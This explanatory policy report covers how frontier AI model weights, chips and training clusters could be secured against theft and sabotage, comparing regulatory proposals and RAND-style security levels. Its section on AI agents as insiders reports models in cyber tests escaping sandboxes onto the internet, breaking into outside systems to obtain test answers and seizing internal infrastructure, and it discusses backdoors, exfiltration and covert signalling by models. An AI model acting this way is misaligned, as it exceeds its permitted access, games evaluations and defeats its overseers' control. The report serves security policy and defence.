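# Securing frontier AI training and hardware while keeping safety research open

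## What would the proposal control, and what would it leave open?

Frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, come from a few companies that run very large computing facilities. Some researchers and companies want governments to require strict security for these facilities, their chips and the finished models. One version of the proposal would also leave research and software for making AI safer free for anyone to use and publish. The reasoning is that a stolen or carelessly released model could help terrorists or a hostile state, while a published method for catching dangerous behaviour mostly helps the people guarding against it. Specialists disagree about how cleanly anyone can separate safety work from the work that needs securing, and the answer depends largely on how companies make these models.

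### How a frontier model gets made

Frontier AI developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. This is most of the computation AI needs. Belfield (2024) puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To build a training cluster, a developer links tens of thousands of these AI chips with fast networks and storage, in one or more data centres.

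The developer trains the model on the cluster. The model starts as a long list of random numbers, called weights. Software feeds it text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This continues for weeks or months. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. It would require tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

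Training leaves the developer with a file of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, and copying the file costs next to nothing.

Developers then choose who gets the model. If it is closed, the company keeps the weights and customers send requests to its computers, so the company can filter answers, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some open-weight models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, as comparable to leading closed models when they came out. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit open-weight models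 with allowing more open research and testing, but point out that users can modify them arbitrarily and run them without oversight, and that their spread is irreversible. Structured access falls between the two, letting outsiders study a model under set conditions without receiving its weights.

### Why start with chips, clusters and weights?

The case for controlling chips is that computing power largely determines what a model can do, and that officials can keep track of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes both claims. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance on standard tests. The models in its chart span about a thousandfold range of computing power. Over a range that wide, computing power probably outweighs every other difference between models, so the correlation is less useful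 for comparing two models trained with similar amounts. The second claim, that officials can track computing power, seems stronger to me.

 Algorithms and data are intangible, whereas inspectors can count chips, locate them and check them against a register.

Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, Belfield notes, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A basic register of chips could begin with reports from six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot stockpile a lasting supply, and a seller that cuts off a buyer keeps some leverage over it.

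Clusters are hard to hide and expensive to build, so a regulator has few companies to watch. Belfield put the number at five to ten. The weights are also first created on these clusters, so a rule that protected only the finished file would leave them exposed during the months of training.

The worry with weights is a single failure, because a thief who copies them gains the product of the whole training run, while a smuggler who diverts a thousand chips gains only those chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the thief can then remove the safeguards. If the weights become public, nobody can recall them.

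Regulators would rather act on what a model can do than on the computing power used to train it, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, so computing power serves as a stand-in. Belfield took 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard threshold in 2024, while the AI developer Anthropic set the line at 10²⁵ in its 2026 proposals. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4 falls between the two, so only the lower threshold would cover it. Belfield concedes that the approach becomes less effective if more computing power stops producing better models, if algorithms become much more efficient, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

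### The proposal itself

Under the proposal, governments would impose binding security and access rules on advanced AI chips, training clusters and the weights of frontier models. They would not restrict safety tests, tools or findings.

Access rules determine who may hold something, and security rules determine how they must guard it. Model weights need both. Chips mostly need access rules. For example, a seller might need a licence that names the buyer, and the buyer might have to report any resale. Clusters mostly need security rules, such as requirements to vet staff and monitor networks.

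Suppose a company trains a frontier model, and a university group has written a test for whether models deceive their users. The company must guard its cluster and weights to the legal standard. The group may post its test, code and results without permission. If the company lends the group a version of the model with the safeguards removed, the group must guard that copy to the same standard, but it may still publish its findings.

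The proposal would require companies to secure their training and hardware against theft, but it would not stop them from training a dangerous system. It would also let them keep safety research private, including alarming test results. Some proponents want a duty to publish as well as the freedom to do so, but that duty would be a separate policy.

Open-weight models are an awkward case because an access rule on frontier weights, read strictly, would stop a developer from posting them for download. Weaker models would stay free, and the threshold would rise with the frontier. The rule would still leave plenty of room for other kinds of openness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, calls for more openness about research, methods and evaluations, which it treats as distinct from openness of weights.

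The boundary of "safety findings" is also unclear. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* says that the company's safety research has repeatedly had unexpected benefits for AI science more broadly. If so, some safety findings will also be algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training cheaper or models more capable, which are among the secrets several proponents want to protect.

### Five proposals compared

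Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would require companies to publish safety policies and risk evaluation results, and would give them incentives to improve security. To protect national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep model weights away from terrorists.

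Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, asks the American government to develop ways to protect AI systems from the most capable states. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) went beyond its earlier proposal with an "Advanced AI Framework" that includes a compulsory security programme.

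| Proponent | Date | What the rules would control | What would stay open | The open half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | September 2024 | Bulk exports of state-of-the-art AI chips | Most other chips; an agency would also promote research and share benefits | Implied |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Developers' safety policies, with incentives for better security | Published evaluation results; no special rule against open weights | Partly stated |
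| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | Chips, weights and "research ideas" | Technology that favours defence, as a general principle | Faintly implied |
| Nevo | 2025 | Hardware, software, staff, buildings, weights and algorithmic insights; tools first, any mandate later | Nothing specified | Absent |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Weights, training infrastructure and internal development processes | Test summaries, risk reports and most of what outside evaluators find | Largely stated |

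Anthropic's 2026 framework comes closest of the five to setting out the bargain in full. Developers would publish a summary of their tests and, at least every six months, a risk report. The public information should let an outsider reach a similar view of the risk to someone who had seen everything. Independent evaluators would have to protect confidential material, including a model's architecture, cost and size, but could generally publish anything else, including criticism of the developer. Developers could redact trade secrets and anything that would harm security, noting in the published version what kind of material they had removed. These promises cover a company's own models and the evaluators it engages, and do not give outsiders a general freedom to build and share safety tools.

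For the other proposals, what would stay open has to be inferred. Belfield's would leave most computing outside the agreement, and its agency would have a duty to promote research, though not safety research specifically. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technology spread widely where it helps defenders more than attackers, a principle that could support keeping safety research open. But they name "research ideas" beside weights as the sensitive core of AI and make no exception for safety research, so a government that followed their text closely could end up classifying much of that research. Nevo calls for access controls on algorithmic insights and does not mention safety research.

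Proponents disagree about how strong the security should be. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to keep out the most capable states. They argue that trying could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Nevo wants to make the higher standard achievable, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities, but asks for "optionality". The government would develop the tools now and decide later whether to require them, so the sprint would prepare for binding rules more than impose them.

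People disagree more sharply about releasing weights. Hendrycks and colleagues favour an international ban on releasing models above certain danger thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. Some who oppose or question broad limits on open weights still support controls on hardware. In July 2026 Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposing any ban on open-weight models as a category. Amodei would keep powerful chips from China, crack down on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The statement responds to critics who had accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports international oversight of computing hardware but argues that restricting access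 to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

### Rival approaches

Under a licensing regime, officials decide whether a developer may carry out a training run or release the resulting model. Belfield sketches how such a regime could develop in stages. At first, developers would notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, and eventually they would have to wait for approval, as rocket launch operators do. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a critique of a white paper that called for standards on developing and deploying models, objects that such rules might not help even if AI did become a catastrophic threat. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that agencies could keep up, because good practice changes every year, and prefer to make developers liable for harm.

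American policy has nonetheless moved towards licensing AI models at the point of release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, uses the term licensing for a framework that the administration had not made public by October. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write a similar system into law, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

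The choice between licensing and security rules depends on which risk is the concern. Security rules protect against theft, but they do little about the risk that a developer's own model may slip out of its control, because the developer can follow the rules and still train that model. The two approaches are also easy to combine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for strong protection of model weights and for a government power, modeled on aviation regulation, to block unsafe models.

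A second rival proposal would regulate only harmful uses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this approach, as in the Texas bill HB 1709, with regulating models, as in California's SB 1047. Regulating uses is attractive because it targets the person who does the harm and leaves developers and researchers alone. Anthropic objected in 2024 that a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to list in advance, though it allowed that distinctions by use may suit some business products. It added that the underlying model is the easiest thing to track because it needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. A security objection is that a rule about permitted uses will not deter someone who has stolen a model's weights to attack a power grid, and the owner can no longer switch the model off.

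The most drastic alternative is to halt frontier development. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Since then, companies have shown more restraint than that argument might suggest. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising a slower pace and suspended work on training its strongest models. Leading executives then signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. These events do not test the harder part of the objection, which concerns rival states.

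A halt would also need many of the systems that the security proposal would build. Verifying that a rival has stopped training requires some knowledge of where the chips are and what the large clusters are doing. A government could therefore adopt the security rules first and keep a halt or a slowdown in reserve. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress in December 2026, is close to a slowdown. It would let a federal body require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to them. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

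## Who might steal or sabotage a frontier model?

Possible thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services. Some attackers may prefer to damage a model and leave the file where it is.

### What a thief gains

A thief who runs a closed model on other computers escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study that introduced the five security levels, concluded that abusing a stolen model requires only the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which would buy more than ten trillion words of output at half a cent per thousand tokens.

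The thief can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the abilities stay in the weights, and a little extra training can remove the refusals. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes researchers who rented a single GPU for about $200 and completely bypassed the safety features of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama 2 is small by current standards, so a frontier model would presumably cost more to alter, but still far less than it cost to train. Better safety training would give only limited protection, because the thief keeps the file and can try any method of removing safeguards that is invented later.

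The value of a stolen model depends on the thief. Terrorists would mainly want a model that no longer refuses requests. A rival state would want the model's abilities. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with a developer that is close to automating AI research. That developer's model could be worth more inside the company than on sale to customers, and a state that stole it could use it to develop the next model.

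Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, which is one reason a spy might also go after algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer can also carry an insight out of the building in their head, without having to copy terabytes of weights.

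### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Each class sets a rough ceiling on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
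| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4 | 100 people from several fields, with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

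The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the full $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion. That seems affordable for a country like the United States, whose Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates, which have money and skilled hackers but start outside the company, and disgruntled researchers, who may have neither but may already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a solid defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The experts it interviewed disagreed about much, especially what states can do, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

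Thiergart and colleagues take the OC5 attacker as their main adversary. It has about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and with access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. Such an attacker could recruit an employee, tamper with a hardware shipment and exploit a software flaw that nobody else has found, all in the same operation.

An operation's budget may understate the threat from a state agency, which can reuse its tools and the access it already has to other people's networks, so its next operation costs much less than a newcomer would have to spend. RAND also mostly assumes that the state is foreign. A company would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government, which has police powers and physical access.

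### How they might get in

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, which can be grouped into five broad kinds. Fifteen of the methods are fairly conventional hacking, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Ten involve physical access to equipment or eavesdropping on it. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Five work through people or organisations, such as a spy bribing an employee. Another five are specific to AI, including distillation, which needs no access to the weights. The last three go through suppliers, for example by slipping malicious code into free software that the developer uses.

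Strong passwords don't stop a bribed engineer, so defenders have to guard against all five kinds of attack. Most of the methods are also feasible for non-state attackers. RAND's experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and judged only eight to be beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores assume an average technology company with basic security, so they probably overstate how easily a criminal group could steal from a well-defended AI developer. However, RAND warns that its list may underestimate states because it cannot include methods that outsiders have not discovered.

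The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could use several methods to steal algorithmic insights, including exploiting exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. These two methods require little skill because the defender has already made the mistake.

### Sabotage is harder to notice

Theft breaches a model's confidentiality, while sabotage attacks its integrity or its availability. A model loses integrity when it no longer does what its developers trained it to do, and availability when they cannot use it or finish training it. A state that has fallen behind might be content to slow a rival's training run, but it might gain more from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular cue triggers. RAND's 38 methods cover only theft, not the poisoning of training data, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want developers to protect the data going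 into a model as well as the model.

An attacker can poison a model by planting material in the data that the developer will train it on. Developers collect much of this data from public websites or buy it from brokers, so the attacker may never have to enter the company's network. Attackers can also tamper with firmware, the low-level software built into servers and chips. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts tampered firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Tampered firmware runs beneath the operating system, where many security tools cannot detect it, and can survive a complete reinstallation. The draft also cites research in which an attack on a GPU's memory made models substantially less accurate.

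A company can watch for a thief moving terabytes out of the building, but a saboteur does not need to take anything out. The damage can also look like normal wear, because some piece of hardware in a cluster of this size fails every day, and sometimes every hour. Some faulty chips produce wrong arithmetic without reporting an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Many such chips pass the manufacturer's tests, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, so an engineer who finds corrupted numbers could reasonably blame a defective chip rather than sabotage. If a run turns out a little worse than planned, developers may see nothing to investigate, since they cannot predict exactly how good a model will be.

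A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model can pass every test that doesn't include the cue. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools for screening data before training are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Their draft requires developers to isolate outside data until software and human reviewers have checked it, and to pay for research into better detection.

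Attackers have already tampered with the software that AI developers share. In December 2022, someone planted a malicious component in the supply chain of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models. In 2024, the criminal group NullBulge poisoned code on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Guo and Tomlinson cite both as supply chain attacks. Neither is known to have sabotaged a frontier training run.

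### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

However, RAND knew in 2024 of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral followed in January 2024. In both cases the source was likely someone with permission to use the weights rather than an intruder.

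In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. In RAND's terms this was an OC3 attack, by one employee who already had access. The files would help someone build the kind of cluster that trains frontier models, though they did not include a frontier model's weights.

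Outsiders have broken into Microsoft and Google, which both develop AI and had invested heavily in security. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion into Microsoft's email, and RAND cites hackers who took source code from the company in 2022. RAND also cites a 2010 press report that an earlier group had gained the ability to alter source code at Google, which a saboteur would want.

### When the insider is an AI agent

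In July 2026 two developers disclosed intrusions in which the attackers were their own models. OpenAI (2026) had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models had been on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

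Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, in one case as early as April. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An older model continued even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to operational failure than to the models' alignment. That seems fair for the open connection, but it explains the older model's behaviour less well.

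Other developers have had similar trouble. Last Week in AI reported that models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reached the live internet during tests that summer. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

No weights were stolen in these incidents. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out, and its test machines had no access to the company's sensitive systems. The OpenAI incident came closer to the access a weight thief would need, because the models also compromised OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that they had taken it over weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

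Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents as possible "insiders", alongside employees, contractors and administrators, because agents act autonomously. Developers use them to write code and run experiments, which requires some of the access a human engineer would have. An agent might pursue its task by means that nobody approved, as OpenAI's models did, or an outsider might take control of it with instructions hidden in a document it reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more mundane danger, in which a coding assistant with broad access shows an employee information they are not supposed to see.

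Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, since such a model might sabotage research or try to copy out its own weights. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and the first draft of their standard has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. Physical limits on what can leave a network probably work well against both states and models. Staff vetting is less useful against models, because a company can't learn anything about an AI agent from a background check and may be running thousands of copies of it.

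Capable models also make RAND's five classes of attacker harder to tell apart. RAND defined the classes in 2024 by the number of skilled people an operation could call on. Since then, OpenAI has concluded from the Hugging Face incident that advanced models can find and exploit new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. If outsiders can obtain such models without safeguards, an attacker with $10,000 may be able to do much more than in 2024.

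### How much comfort is an empty record?

The lack of a confirmed theft could mean that few people have tried, that the defences have worked, or that nobody has found out.

It is reasonable to guess that attackers made few attempts in the early years, when a stolen model offered less and many attackers could use open-weight models that were nearly as good and free. That explanation becomes less convincing as models grow more valuable. Good defence may well explain why ordinary criminals have failed, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of state thefts, since Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, and intruders have got into American intelligence agencies.

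There is better evidence that intrusions go unnoticed or unreported. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Claude models broke into three organisations using basic techniques, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed. Those organisations were not guarding frontier weights, and a frontier developer should be better at spotting a transfer of several terabytes, although it would not find any files missing, because copying leaves the originals in place.

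The lack of reported thefts is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially puts the chance that criminals have stolen a frontier model at 50%. Criminals tend to sell or publish what they take, so assume their theft would have an 80% chance of becoming public. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate to about 17%. If the suspected thief is instead an intelligence service that would use the model quietly, with a 10% chance of exposure, hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to only about 47%. Sabotage may be even less likely to come to light, because the developer would first have to realise that the fault was deliberate.

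## How are model weights and training runs protected?

A developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights, so most of the protection has to work in advance. Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use. Encrypting the stored file is easy, but chips have to decrypt the weights to run them, researchers have to experiment on them, and a company that sells access has to let outsiders' requests reach them.

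### RAND's five security levels

RAND matches each class of attacker (OC) with a security level (SL). A system at SL1 should probably stop OC1 attacks, one at SL2 should probably stop OC2 attacks, and so on. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND compiled the measures with help from experts it interviewed, and offers them as benchmarks for security teams, not as a certification standard.

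Security level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateur attackers. It requires ordinary good practice for a company that rents servers from a big cloud provider. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, such as a text message. The company installs software updates within about two weeks and logs who opens the weights. SL1 does not prohibit keeping a copy of the weights on an employee's laptop.

SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers who put little effort into the particular target. It requires weights to be stored only on servers, under strong encryption, with the decryption keys in a separate key management system. Staff who handle the weights must log in with a physical security key, a small device that protects against fake login pages designed to steal passwords. An outside firm must test the defences. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, who are among the biggest risks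 for a company at this level.

SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders to the list of attackers a company defends against. The company stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make more copies on their own. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve copying the full weights. Bribing one engineer or stealing one password therefore gives an attacker only part of what they need. The company screens staff with access every six months. It also pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, and gives that team employee credentials to simulate an insider attack.

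At SL4, which should stop most ordinary operations by the leading states, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It keeps the weights on machines that are physically separate from everything else, and each connection to the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Engineers remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules, and may fill the USB ports with epoxy. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve one overnight.

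SL5 is meant to defend against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. The company makes its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable source, and engineers use mathematical proofs to verify key hardware components. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

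The upper levels also require more layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer only if it should hold after all the others have failed. The numbers rise because states hoard "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not know about. A couple of layers that hold against an attacker with two zero-days might fail against one with fifty.

The lower security levels deserve a good deal of confidence, since RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a company could meet every SL5 benchmark and still have its weights stolen. The levels are therefore better evidence of what a company has done than of which attackers it would stop.

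### Letting researchers use weights they cannot copy

Researchers can do most work on a model without having a copy of its weights. RAND describes three ways a company at SL3 can let staff work with the weights while making the weights hard to steal.

The company can keep the weights on its server and let users perform only a short list of approved operations. A customer sends in text and gets text back. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model sends in data, receives the model's output and returns a correction. Before approving an operation, reviewers have to consider how an attacker could use it to steal the weights. Even a function that reports the value of a single weight could expose the whole model if a script called it a trillion times.

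A second option is to let researchers run any code they like but limit how much data they can take out. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and elsewhere suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 accounts. These limits conflict. For a model of one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB, the 1% limit allows 10 GB a year, while 50 researchers using their full quotas could take out 600 GB. To meet the annual limit, the company would have to cut each quota to about 17 MB a month. The 1 GB quota works well against a lone insider, who would need more than 80 years to remove the whole terabyte.

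Finally, the company can put a copy of the model on computers in a sealed room with no network. Researchers there may run and inspect anything, as long as no storage device goes in or out. This gives researchers the most flexibility, but it costs more and is hard to scale.

RAND's benchmark would give up to 100 people the output-limited access, let 50 use the sealed room, and let only 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless only a few tens of people at most have access. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces partly ease this dispute because fewer people then need direct access, but they also hinder safety work. RAND points out that popular software for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, gives its users full access to the weights and so fails all three tests.

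### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings, chips and staff

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is meant to turn SL5 into something a company could build. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for their contributions, though this does not imply that they endorse the standard.

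Version 0.1 contains 43 controls in ten families. All but one come from SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, with added guidance on applying them to frontier AI. They are a small part of what SL5 would need. The task force chose them because they take years to put in place, so a company that waited until it felt threatened would be too late. Chip designers, for instance, have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a customer who asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation of chips. Constructing secure buildings and training and vetting staff also take a long time.

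The draft sorts its measures into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain.

### A small network inside an isolated one

The network stream starts with an "air gap", meaning the network used to develop and run the most sensitive models has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold only machines that need to read the weights directly, including those that train, fine-tune or run the model.

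Nothing runs in an enclave unless someone has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the program. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively there, which is how much research normally happens. To limit the harm to research, the draft leaves the surrounding network more permissive, so that researchers, and AI models doing research, can try out unreviewed code there in confined environments.

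The public cannot use a model kept on an air-gapped network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit because they assume a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research. A company that also wants to sell the model will need a copy outside that network, and thieves will target that copy. RAND encountered the same problem and concluded that protecting publicly used models at SL5 needs more research and development.

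### How slow should the exit be?

Each enclave also has an egress limit, a cap on the rate at which data can leave. The hardware enforces this cap, for example with a cable that cannot carry data any faster. The cap therefore still holds when other defences fail, such as when an attacker steals a password or exploits an unknown software flaw.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or eight trillion bits. A thief could steal it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

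A thief may not need the whole file, though. Models still work reasonably well when engineers compress each weight to four bits, which would halve the size of this one. Part of a model may also be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the model's size in memory.

| Outbound limit | Full file (1 TB) | Compressed to four bits (0.5 TB) | One-tenth size (0.1 TB) |
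|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 50 GB per year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The last row applies RAND's tentative figure for SL4, 5% of the size of the weights per year, to this model. That is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than many dial-up modems of the 1990s. Such a low rate makes sense given how long a skilled intruder can go unnoticed. A 93-day theft gives the company three months to catch a criminal gang, but that is not long enough against an intelligence service that can stay in a network for years.

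A training cluster can run under a tight cap on outbound data because, although it takes in huge amounts of data, it needs to send out little beyond measurements and logs during the run. When the company needs to move the weights, staff can carry them on encrypted disks under guard.

A cap on outbound data offers less protection for a cluster that serves customers, because the cluster has to send out so much data. If it produces a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, its legitimate output is 4 TB a day, four times the size of the model. A cap that allows this much traffic would also allow someone to copy out the weights in six hours. A thief who disguised the weights as 1% of normal traffic could take the full terabyte in 25 days.

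RAND describes a "heated debate" over limiting the amount of output. Some of its experts thought such limits incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The disagreement probably arises partly because the first view fits a training cluster and the second fits a busy public service. A serving cluster has to rely more on controlling the content of its output than the amount. Specialised hardware can let through only the model's answers, and monitoring software can look for output that no human would read. A thief may still be able to hide data in ordinary-looking text.

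To make a tight egress cap more practical, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies delete the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarise results before they leave the enclave. They leave the size of the cap as an open question. Both they and RAND warn that egress limits work only if models are much larger than the output anyone needs from them. If small models become dangerous, the limits will not protect them. The limits already do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can fit in a short document.

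### Rooms and people

The draft's rules for buildings draw on those for the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Every machine on the isolated network, and every desk with access to it, sits in a "Red Zone" with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. The zone normally has no windows or wireless devices. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

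The walls also have to block radio waves. Working computers emit faint electromagnetic signals and draw power in patterns, and a well-equipped listener nearby can sometimes recover data from either. Racks that hold the weights therefore need shielding that cuts signal strength to one ten-billionth. The draft's second, unusual reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying these emissions.

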